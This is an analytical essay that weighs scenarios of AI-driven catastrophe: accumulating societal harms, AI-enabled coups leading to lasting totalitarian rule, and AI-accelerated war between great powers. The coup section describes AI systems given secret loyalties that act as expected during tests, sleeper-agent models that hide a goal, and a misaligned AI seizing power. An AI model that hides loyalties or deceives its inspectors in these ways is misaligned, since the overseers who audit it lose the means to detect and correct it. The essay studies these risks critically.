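Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life. She groups the harms that have built up by then under the acronym MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

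AI-generated fakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. People can no longer be sure that a message from a friend is genuine. Criminals break into household devices and combine them into networks that can attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies have adopted the kind of mass surveillance once associated with authoritarian states, and citizens censor themselves because they assume someone is watching.

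In this scenario, the economy is equally bad. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. A universal basic income has fallen short because companies resist the taxes needed to fund it. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead rival blocs with separate technologies and currencies, and smaller countries must join one or risk isolation.

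The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack that hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets, already unstable from manipulation, collapse, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order together. AI systems make more mistakes in the unfamiliar conditions, so hospitals and communication networks start to fail. Each government is busy with its own crisis and cannot help organise a global response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation collapses and may never recover.

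### Which links have evidence

The evidence is best for the early harms. Kasirzadeh cites the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece, the use of Pegasus spyware against civil society in Poland, and research on self-censorship under surveillance in Uganda and Zimbabwe. She also cites an experiment in which, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity and it proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours. These cases show that the harms are possible and that some are already happening, but not that all of them will become severe in most countries by 2040.

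There is some evidence that failures spread. Kasirzadeh cites studies of chain reactions in automated trading and of the large blackouts of 2003, as well as mathematical models in which a failure in one network brings down another that depends on it. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss the same models and warn that these do not establish a path to extinction or permanent collapse. Applying the models to real power grids requires knowing which services depend on which and how they are protected.

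The claim that AI gradually makes societies less able to absorb shocks rests mainly on judgement. In *Expert Assessment* (2025), a specialist in food and water security argues that farmers who rely too heavily on any one technology become less resilient. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect across a whole society.

Kasirzadeh stipulates the 40% job loss, the distribution of wealth, the failure of basic income and the attack on three continents. The nearest precedent that Hendrycks and colleagues give for such an attack is much smaller. In 2015 a Russian military unit hacked the Ukrainian power grid and left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours. Kasirzadeh also does not say who carries out the 2040 attack or what they hope to gain. This is easy to miss in a systems model, which describes how disturbances spread and can leave out the people who decide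 to cause them.

She also assumes the most important link, the one from a terrible crisis to a permanent collapse. She answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by saying that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. But the pandemic is evidence that disruption spreads quickly, and the world recovered from it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a much longer failure to recover would not prove that the loss was permanent.

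One problem is that every feedback in the scenario makes things worse, as Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?*. Kasirzadeh does allow for local recoveries in her general model, and she lists as an open question how to tell when corrective forces will stop working. She recommends testing the hypothesis with computer simulations. Until those are run with realistic estimates of how strongly each harm affects the others, researchers can use the model to identify which connections to investigate, but not to determine whether the catastrophe would happen.

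Even so, the model is useful for deciding how to govern AI. She thinks decisive risks require central control of the most advanced AI, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons, and accumulative risks require many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system.

Her two hypotheses do not cover every political catastrophe. A government could gradually build a surveillance state and then rule permanently, without any collapse. This case is not decisive, because no abrupt event occurs, and it does not fit her definition of accumulative, because no shock brings society down. She accepts that other pathways may exist, and a scenario about a stable dictatorship or a lasting class order will often need one, because its danger comes from the system's stability.

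### A dated narrative

The perfect storm is also a narrative with a date. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is much more detailed and follows a race between the United States and China almost month by month. To write such a story, the writer has to decide what each actor knows at each moment and whether there is enough time for everything to happen. For example, a writer who gives a government three weeks to respond has to say what it does in those weeks.

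Dates also make a scenario easier to check. Kasirzadeh places the start of rapid AI deployment in the late 2020s. If the job losses began in 2028 and continued at an even pace, about 10% of the jobs that existed before 2025 would be gone by 2031. If fewer were gone by then, later losses would have to come faster for her scenario to hold, but it would not be refuted, because she does not say how the losses build up.

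A narrative hides uncertainty because it follows one path, and readers cannot tell whether its author thought a given development almost certain or merely possible. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes this as typical of work on catastrophic AI risk. Researchers disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers in them, and they usually leave that disagreement implicit in the prose or spread it over several stories. An author can reduce the problem by marking where the story could have gone differently and saying how likely each development seemed.

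### Recording a chain so that others can check it

Testing a scenario requires breaking it into parts, and two readers may do this differently. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) proposes a standard record. The record lists the hazard (the source of possible harm), the event that releases it, and the consequence. A flowchart then shows the steps in between and where protective measures could interrupt them. Chin also includes a historical precedent and notes how it differs from the scenario.

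For the gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. Since most people want capable AI, Chin concludes that protection has to come late in the chain, for example by ensuring that people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs. The precedent is the flash crash of 2010. It was over within half an hour, but the switch to automated trading that made it possible had taken years. Chin notes that nobody lost their life or autonomy in the crash.

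Each record also describes the risk along seven dimensions:

- intent: whether someone means to cause the harm
- competency: whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful
- entity: whether humans, AI systems or both cause it
- polarity: whether it comes from one agent or from the interaction of several
- linearity: whether the causes form a simple chain or include feedback
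- reach: whether the harm falls on the people involved or on outsiders
- order: whether it is a direct effect of AI or a consequence of an earlier effect

These labels show which kinds of protection might work for several risks at once. Checks on customers, for example, help against deliberate misuse but do little about unintended harm.

The format makes the weakness of Chin's war scenario easy to see. The hazard is a destabilised geopolitical environment, the consequence is international conflict, and under "event" Chin writes that any event could be the trigger. That may well be true, but an observer could not use it to tell whether the chain had begun. Chin acknowledges that each record covers only one possible pathway and gives no probabilities.

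The format becomes more useful with an entry for every link, stating how well the evidence supports it, what people would see if it were happening, and what could stop it. The perfect storm would then look something like this:

| Link | Support | What people would see | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and fakes destroy public trust | Documented cases of surveillance and self-censorship; the scale is assumed | Trust in government and news falls in many countries, most of all where surveillance grows | Courts and elections that punish abuse |
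| Automation removes 40% of jobs | Stipulated | Employment falls year after year in many industries, with little new work | New kinds of work; taxes that pay for a basic income |
| One attack disables grids on three continents | Stipulated; the precedent is regional and brief | Distant grids share the same vulnerable software; smaller attacks cross borders | Manual controls and independent backup systems |
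| Blackouts bring down markets and public order | Past failures and network models | Smaller blackouts already cause financial losses and unrest far away | Trading halts, emergency supplies, local cooperation |
| Civilisation never recovers | Stipulated | Repeated attempts to rebuild fail for a reason that will not go away | Regions that escape the damage; surviving skills and tools |

Laying out the links like this lets a reader who doubts the attack on three continents replace it with an attack on one country and see which later links still follow. The blackout might still cause a financial crisis, but the link to permanent collapse would be much harder to defend, since most of the world would have power and could help with repairs.

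## A worked scenario of lasting totalitarian rule

A totalitarian government tries to control almost every part of its subjects' lives, usually through violence, surveillance and an official ideology. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) writes that such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Most of these regimes fell or became much milder within a few decades, so none was an existential catastrophe. Anyone who claims that AI could make the next one permanent has to explain why it would not end as the others did.

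### Why earlier regimes ended

The Nazis ruled Germany for twelve years and lost power through military defeat. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and the Communist Party fell in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. In extracts from his chapter published on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or humanity was lucky. He thinks totalitarianism probably does not count as a global catastrophic risk in the first case, but is one of the most important if it was luck and future rulers can learn from history.

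Caplan thinks that whether totalitarian rule lasts depends mostly on the people who inherit power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he said that the Soviet Union could have stayed as it was, but its leaders lost faith in the system. They could see freer countries growing richer. Those countries also gained a military advantage, because totalitarian states invent little. A regime could protect its future leaders from outside influence, but it would then fall further behind its rivals. Caplan concludes that the two greatest dangers are technology that helps solve the problem of succession, and political movement towards a world government, which would leave no freer country for comparison. He estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years (Econlib, 2008).

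History supports this explanation only in part. The Kim family in North Korea has passed power from father to son twice, next door to a much richer South Korea. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a reader asks why successors elsewhere lost their nerve if ruthless repression works and war gives dictators an excuse for it. Joseph Torigian of American University argues on the podcast Horns of a Dilemma that Khrushchev and Deng won power through intrigue and promises to potential supporters, so their rise is weak evidence that the elite wanted reform.

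Reform can also stall or go backwards. In Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), the political scientist Minxin Pei describes a moment in October 1987 when the Chinese party leadership could have given the reformer Zhao Ziyang more authority. Pei puts the chance of this at less than half. The leadership did not do it, and the Tiananmen protests and their suppression followed eighteen months later. A ruler's death gives a regime an opportunity to change, but the successor may not take it, and any change may not last.

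### A small group gains control of the leading AI systems

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines how one person or a small group could seize a state by using AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. One of its stories begins when the president of the country that leads in AI cites a threat from abroad and puts all the country's most advanced AI development under one new agency. The president and a few officials have full use of the agency's systems, and everyone else gets weaker versions.

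Forethought gives several reasons why control of advanced AI could narrow. By April 2025 only three companies had ever led on a well-known test of difficult science questions, and the rising cost of training would keep most newcomers out. Once AI can do AI research, the first project to automate it could pull away from its competitors. A commission of the US Congress had already called for a government AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Control could also narrow inside each project. Many researchers now need access to the best models for their work, but if AI replaced those researchers, only a few executives or officials might still have access.

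Some of this has begun. Companies use their models internally for months before releasing them, and Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. But *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that competitors will soon have comparable abilities, and that eventually so will models anyone can download. The post considers this dangerous too, because it would then take fewer people to disrupt a country at a critical moment. However, the spread of AI would mainly hinder a group that wants to rule for ever, since its opponents would soon have similar tools. The scenario therefore depends on an unusually large lead, or on a government that can stop others from catching up.

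### AI replaces the people who could refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers, police officers, tax collectors and engineers, and can't carry out an order if enough of them refuse it. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and its leaders had to persuade or pay all of them. Forethought argues that AI could remove this limit, because a ruler could replace workers who have their own consciences and interests with systems that obey one person.

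In the scenario, the army buys autonomous weapons during a confrontation with a rival state. Developers train the weapons to follow both the law and the president's orders, but in the rush nobody settles which takes priority. The president also replaces civil servants with AI, starting with offices where staff have delayed or leaked his plans. Each change has an ordinary justification, such as speed or cost, and the president need not have planned a coup when he made them.

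A developer could also give the systems a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company orders its internal systems to make the next generation loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successors. Years later, the army buys weapons designed by a later generation. The army's inspectors may find nothing, especially if the company's AI is much better than theirs and can behave as expected during a test. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But in 2025 Forethought judged that such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that nobody could yet put it into a prominent model unnoticed.

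The physical side of this link has the weakest support. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks. A ruler who controls only software still depends on the people who carry guns and repair power lines. But robots would not have to replace the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

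AI could also be a better check on rulers than people have been. If developers trained every military system to refuse illegal orders, a would-be dictator would face an army that nobody could bribe or frighten. But in a constitutional crisis, the courts, the legislature and the president may disagree about what is legal, and officers may not want weapons that decide such questions. Observers can watch for this link in procurement rules, which will show whose orders the systems must obey and whether one supplier built most of them.

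### The group takes power or keeps it

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but almost none took place in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be. Forethought describes four ways in which military AI could bypass that loyalty, and considers how AI could help with older methods.

| Route | How it works | Forethought's proposed defence |
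|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Weapons obey one leader even when the orders are illegal | Divide control so that nobody commands enough systems for a coup |
| Secret loyalty | Weapons obey someone outside the chain of command | Audit the models and buy from several independent developers |
| Hacking | A group with far better hacking tools disables some weapons and takes over others | Use the best AI to find and repair flaws before the army deploys the weapons |
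| Secret build-up | Automated factories produce a private army before anyone notices | Put AI weapons research under close government oversight |
| Gradual takeover from office | A leader uses AI to win elections, prosecute opponents and find legal loopholes | Ban partisan use of government AI and give the legislature equally good systems |

The president in the scenario takes the last route. AI advisers help his party win large majorities. He prosecutes opponents selectively, blames a foreign state for a cyberattack that his own side carried out, and uses the emergency to dissolve the legislature. A ruler who is already a dictator can skip these steps and only has to keep power. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* cites data from V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, which classes about half the world's countries as autocratic.

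A coup is one of several ways control could become this narrow. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's 2025 profile for 80,000 Hours, describes three routes. People can use AI to seize an institution. A company or state can become so rich that existing institutions no longer constrain it, especially if governments come to depend on taxes on AI and lose a reason to look after their citizens. Or most people can lose the ability to understand what is happening and act together. In her illustration, executives on a government AI council never seize power. Their AI systems write most of the proposals, assess the options and filter the news, and every major decision goes the executives' way. Hadshar reports that experts disagree about which route matters most, and she calls the economic one "quite speculative". She worries most about combinations, since wealth buys political influence and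 a confused public cannot resist it.

Nearly everyone has a reason to prevent this, including most powerful people, who would lose out to whichever rival succeeded. Forethought thinks safeguards would deter many attempts, because most leaders would seize power only if it were easy. It puts some hope in contracts, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. A dispute tested that hope in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to lift its limits on military use of its models. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. A developer can therefore refuse a government's demands, but it may be punished and the government can look for another supplier. Contracts are a much stronger safeguard if several developers insist on the same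 limits or a legislature writes them into law.

### Surveillance prevents organised opposition

The president's opponents now have to find one another, agree on a plan and act at the same time. Earlier secret police forces could intercept far more conversations than their staff could understand. AI can read all of them, connect them with people's movements and purchases, and identify a group while it has only a few members. Forethought points out that governments often lack the staff to fully use their legal powers, so a ruler with cheap AI labour could greatly expand surveillance without new laws. Strikes would also lose much of their force if AI did the strikers' work.

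Governments want such tools. The phone hacking in Greece and Poland that Kasirzadeh cites did not need advanced AI. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts, probably run from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with software that searched social media for posts about protests in Western countries. The users said the results went to Chinese security services.

None of these cases comes close to making opposition impossible. In Poland, the party that governed while the state used Pegasus spyware lost power after the 2023 election. 80,000 Hours notes that new technology can also help people share information and support a resistance movement. Surveillance is weakest against people who keep their views to themselves. An official who secretly hates the regime leaves little for a computer to find, and may act only when the ruler looks vulnerable. More advanced lie detection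 could expose such officials, but it would have to make few mistakes and work on people who know they are being tested. If it wrongly accused 1% of loyal officials every year, many of them would soon have a reason to plot against the ruler.

### The ruler's death no longer matters

If all the earlier steps have happened, the world has a terrible regime but, by Bostrom's and Greaves's tests of permanence, not yet an existential catastrophe. The rest of the scenario has to make the regime last, which is difficult. A regime with a 1% chance of ending each year has a 37% chance of surviving for a century (0.99^100), but only about one chance in 23,000 of surviving for a thousand years (0.99^1,000). To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to keep the yearly chance below about one in 1.4 million, which no human government has come anywhere near.

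The risk could change from year to year, though. It may be high while the ruler still needs human helpers and fall steeply once he does not. Lasting rule would then depend on whether any technology could push the risk low enough.

In their report on artificial general intelligence and lock-in, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an AI enforcer that copies itself could make totalitarian rule last. MacAskill and Assadi took the enforcer in their scenario from this report. In the scenario, the president gives the AI control of the weapons and the surveillance system and instructs it to preserve his form of rule. The AI would keep exactly the goals it had on the first day, whereas a human heir might lose faith, as Caplan thinks the Soviet leaders did.

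Part of this argument is sound engineering. Suppose the regime stores its AI in 15 places, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage each year. At the end of each year, the regime repairs any copy that differs from the majority. The AI is lost only if at least eight copies fail in the same year, and the chance of that is less than one in a trillion per year. Under these assumptions, damage to the copies would not stop the regime from lasting a million years.

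But the calculation covers only damage to stored data. If the developers misunderstood the president's wishes or trained the AI badly, all 15 copies contain the same mistake. Even a correct goal may drift as the AI learns, as the commenter on *Against Maxipok* objected. An instruction to keep the party in power is clear while the party has members and offices, but it becomes much less clear after ten thousand years of new technology, new kinds of minds and settlements in space.

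The president also has to decide who can change the AI's instructions. If he keeps that power, anyone who steals his credentials or forces him to use them can take over the state, and his heirs will fight over the credentials when he dies. If he gives the power up, he has to entrust his life and rule to a machine he can no longer correct. A cautious dictator might put off the decision for years and even die before making it. This dilemma seems to be the most neglected weakness in the argument, because it does not depend on any limit to the technology.

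Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, conceded in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his account of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report to support it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later made a much more detailed case that permanent rule is technically feasible, but they did not show that a real ruler would achieve it.

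### No outside rival can challenge it

Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. A regime that wants to last therefore has to rule the world or become impossible to attack. Past conquerors fell far short of ruling the world. The British Empire covered about 25% of the world's land at its height, and the Mongol Empire about 20%. Communist governments ruled about a third of the world's people in the mid-1980s.

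AI might give one state a much larger advantage than any of these had. 80,000 Hours compares it to the American advantage in the Gulf War, in which computing and precision weapons proved overwhelming. A state with such a lead might only have to threaten its rivals to make them submit. It could then monitor their research and destroy any project that might let them catch up.

Hadshar also considers a peaceful version, in which one country outgrows everyone else. If it started with a quarter of world output and grew by 30% a year while the others grew by 3%, it would produce 99% of the world's output after about 25 years. But it would have to keep its AI to itself throughout that time, while the others could copy the technology, form alliances or threaten war, and several of them have nuclear weapons. A regime could overcome these obstacles only with reliable defences against those weapons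 or with growth so fast that nobody had time to react.

Caplan worries more about a world government that countries set up for good reasons, such as preventing pandemics or controlling dangerous AI. They might give it inspectors and surveillance powers. A totalitarian movement could then capture it from within, as the Nazis captured the German state, and no outside power would be left to resist. 80,000 Hours accepts this danger but thinks the world may need strong international institutions to manage the same threats, and does not claim to know how to balance that need against the danger. This trade-off is hardest for bodies that can command force. A dictator would gain much less by capturing an agency that inspects data centres but has to ask its member states to act on the results.

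The regime might also stop at its own borders and keep everyone else out. 80,000 Hours suspects that control of one great power is the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future, because such a state could oppress its people indefinitely and influence matters such as how space is governed. But its leaders would face Caplan's dilemma again, because they could still see how people lived elsewhere. The exception is a world divided among several totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, where people in one state would not see better lives in another.

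### What could still end the regime

A split among the rulers is most likely early on. The president's generals and ministers know that AI may soon replace them too, and Forethought expects that a ruler could discard even his closest allies after a coup. They therefore have a strong reason to move against him while he still needs them. He can try to automate their work before they realise the danger, but they are best placed to notice. Once he no longer depends on anyone, a split can no longer end his rule.

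The dictator's AI might fail or turn on him. Forethought warns that if one developer's systems design most of the army's weapons, the weapons may share flaws. Hackers could exploit those flaws to stage a coup, but rebels or a foreign state could equally exploit them to undo one. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong discussion of Forethought's report, argues that anyone who attempts such a coup makes it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power, because the plotters have to trust the AI and cannot easily use other people to control it. An AI takeover would end the dictatorship without freeing anybody. A selfish plotter who believes this argument also has a reason to hesitate.

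Dictators also make disastrous mistakes. Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* gives Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait as examples, and traces such decisions to a leader's miscalculation combined with institutions that leave better-informed people unable to stop him. An excellent AI adviser might prevent these errors. But a ruler who chooses an AI for its loyalty, as he chose his ministers, may get one that tells him what he wants to hear. A regime that had conquered the world could survive many blunders that would have destroyed it while it had enemies.

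Finally, the ruler might change his mind. Hadshar observes that a dictator certain of staying in power has less reason to censor or torture people, and that some of those who end up in control might want to improve the world. But Caplan writes that twentieth-century regimes needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power and used the rest to turn people into willing servants of the state. A ruler with that aim would not stop the brutality once he felt safe. Changing his mind would also do little good if he had already handed control to an AI that nobody could instruct.

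*Stable totalitarianism*, a version of the same 80,000 Hours profile that includes its rough calculation, puts the chance of success at 5% for a dictator who has the necessary technology and tries to make his rule permanent. It stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. The estimate is low partly because it assumes other people and states will resist, so the chance would be higher if everyone relied on the estimate and did nothing.

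## A worked scenario of war between great powers

A ruler who wants to control the world has to defeat or outgrow every rival, and the rivals may fight before he can. War could also start without a dictator if one government believes another is about to gain an overwhelming lead in AI. Scenarios of such a war often combine the claims that AI makes war more likely, that it makes war more destructive, and that humanity would never recover. Each claim needs its own evidence. An AI system that gives generals bad advice could raise the chance of war without making any weapon deadlier, and a war could kill billions of people and still leave survivors who rebuild.

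Suppose the United States gathers its best AI developers into one secret government project. China's leaders learn that the project may soon automate AI research, and they have to decide how to respond.

### Why states fight when a deal would cost less

The political scientist James Fearon gave the best-known account of this kind of decision in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys lives and wealth, so there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Say that China and the United States are in dispute over something worth 100 points to each. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war for it, and each would lose 10 points' worth of lives and wealth in the fighting. Each can then expect 40 points from war (50 − 10), so any deal that gives each more than 40 is better for both. Explaining a war between them means explaining why they did not make such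 a deal.

Fearon thought that rational leaders fail to agree mainly for two reasons. They may know things about their own strength or resolve that the other side does not, and have reasons to bluff. Or they may be unable to promise credibly that they will keep a deal, especially if one side will soon be strong enough to break it. He gave less weight to disputes over things that nobody can divide, because states can usually offer something else to compensate. He assumed that leaders bear the losses from war and weigh them sensibly. A leader who would lose office by making concessions may fight even when a good deal is available.

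### A rival close to decisive AI

In the scenario, Chinese intelligence reports that within two years the United States would have a 90% chance of winning a war. The United States could then expect 80 points from fighting (90 − 10), so it would leave China no more than 20. China can expect 40 by fighting now. The United States could promise China 45, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it was stronger. In this simple model, the weakening state prefers to fight now if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Here China's chance falls by 40 points, and the combined losses are 20.

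*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains how AI could shift power this far. A developer with one AI that did world-class research at 100 times human speed could run 10,000 copies of it. Even if research as a whole sped up only tenfold, ten years of progress would take one. The leading state might then gain a "strategic monopoly", a lead so large that nuclear weapons no longer protect its rivals. Fear of this could tempt them to attack first. In the early nuclear age, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Governments resisted the temptation both times, even though a rival was about to acquire the most powerful weapon in existence.

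Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that the former US official Jacob Stokes has already called for preparations that include strikes on Chinese data centres. According to Developpez.com, Stokes also calls this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AI for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals.

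Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could prevent war. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If any state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable its AI project, first by covert cyberattack and if necessary by bombing the data centres. To keep this arrangement stable, states would tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

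Nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. China might therefore strike too early, at a project that was never going to succeed. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other in order to control AI, and proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. RAND, an American research organisation, has published a similar strategy called "AGI Rideout", under which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against rivals' new weapons. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all mental work. Under the sabotage regime, however, if resilience meant that a cyberattack could no longer stop the American project, China would have to accept the project or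 use more force.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that states need not get this far. People who favour a race tend to see a prisoner's dilemma. For example, two states might get 3 points each if both hold back and 2 each if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each state then scores higher by racing, whatever the other does. But racing also endangers the leader, since rivals have a reason to attack a state that cannot credibly promise not to dominate them. If these dangers cut the score for racing alone from 4 points to 2, each state would do better to hold back, provided it trusted the other to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they doubt that any opponent is, and point out that each side's behaviour affects what the other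 does.

### A first strike against nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons weaken the case for preventive war. If each side would lose 150 points by fighting, more than the whole prize is worth, no fall in China's chance of winning could justify starting a war. To choose war, leaders would have to believe that it would stay limited, that defeat would be as bad as destruction, or that they could disarm the other side before it fired.

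*Superintelligence Strategy* describes several ways AI might make a disarming strike possible. It could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stopped any surviving missiles. Fearon disputes this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment, with a plan nobody can rehearse. Suppose there are 200 targets and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all of them is about 13% (0.99^200), and one surviving submarine could carry enough warheads to destroy several cities.

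The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. It can build decoys, move its launchers along random routes and station submarines in large lakes, out of reach of enemy navies. It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks and send orders in random codes printed on paper. These codes have become more attractive now that AI has found weaknesses in cryptography. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port.

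Fearon concludes that AI is unlikely to let any state, however rich, conquer a nuclear power. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with the US economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. He compares an intense conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, rather than to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. The side that cares more may outbid the stronger one. In his account, war is still possible, particularly over places that both sides care about intensely, such as Taiwan.

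Fearon's argument is weakest on timing. Decoys and submarines take years to build, and the scenario assumes that AI improves much faster. He grants that even a partial improvement in first-strike weapons could set off a dangerous arms race. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to fire. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so China's leaders might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible.

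### A crisis that moves faster than its leaders

In the scenario, China damages the American project with a cyberattack. The United States traces the attack and retaliates, and both navies move towards Taiwan. Each president has a few hours to judge what the other intends, with AI systems summarising thousands of reports. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's systems could already make such a crisis worse by speeding up escalation, overloading leaders with information and amplifying blind spots in human judgement.

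Something like the first step has happened. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Sources told Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the report was false and that the military had used AI to produce it. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that an analyst had generated it with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and that the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle's title goes further than the evidence, because China might have responded to the seizure of a ship with only a protest. But the incident shows that a false report written by AI can lead one nuclear power to prepare to use force against another's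 ship.

The scenario also shows the limits of a popular safeguard, human control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep this control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites their agreement and a US law on human control, and predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war soon. But a person also controlled the ship report in the scenario, and it still misled the military. A president with sole authority to order a launch is as vulnerable to a false warning as the analysts who supply it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* therefore suggests, among other measures, that governments could agree on human involvement in early-warning systems.

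Leaders might also use nuclear weapons even when their information is good. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes hundreds of simulated crises in which AI played the leaders and weighed escalation against restraint. Nuclear first use tended to come when one side was about to lose the conventional war in its region, well before the state itself was in danger. Real leaders may behave very differently from AI, but the author had reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises. In this scenario, the most dangerous moment may therefore come when one navy is losing near Taiwan, even if every warning system works.

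### Strength that neither side can measure

Now suppose China and the United States each think they have a 65% chance of winning. Each expects 55 points from war (65 − 10), and no division of 100 points can give both that much. At least one side is wrong, but neither can easily prove which. Spies can count tanks and missiles, but the quality of secret software is much harder to judge. A state also can't demonstrate a cyberweapon without helping its rival repair the flaw the weapon exploits.

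Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that this uncertainty is the main danger. She thinks a faster, more open race might be safer because states would spend less time guessing, and that AGI itself could reduce misunderstandings by improving predictions. Miles Brundage instead sees speed as the problem, since competitors who hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, but states racing for a military advantage have strong reasons to hide their progress, so a faster race is likely to be more secretive.

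Uncertainty can also deter an attack. Fearon notes that when both sides are good at hacking, neither can be sure its own weapons will work, so a complex attack becomes riskier. He calls this "a mild force for peace". This effect would disappear if one side could clear its own networks of intruders while disabling the other's.

### Whether politics or technology starts wars

Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak examine most of these mechanisms in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*. According to RAND's summary, AI could give a state new opportunities for aggression, provoke preventive war, make war look cheaper, cause social upheaval that leaders try to distract their people from, take military action by accident, or give bad advice. The researchers think none of these is likely to cause a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons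 discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight add protection. World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?* quotes their conclusion that "decisions to start wars are fundamentally about politics, not technology".

This is a good answer to stories in which a new weapon leads to war by itself. Governments have lived through many shifts in power without fighting, and the ship incident ended without a war. Research on whether cheaper war makes leaders more willing to fight also gives these stories little support so far. According to RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), existing studies suggest that uncrewed weapons might affect leaders' readiness to use force, but the effect remains unclear.

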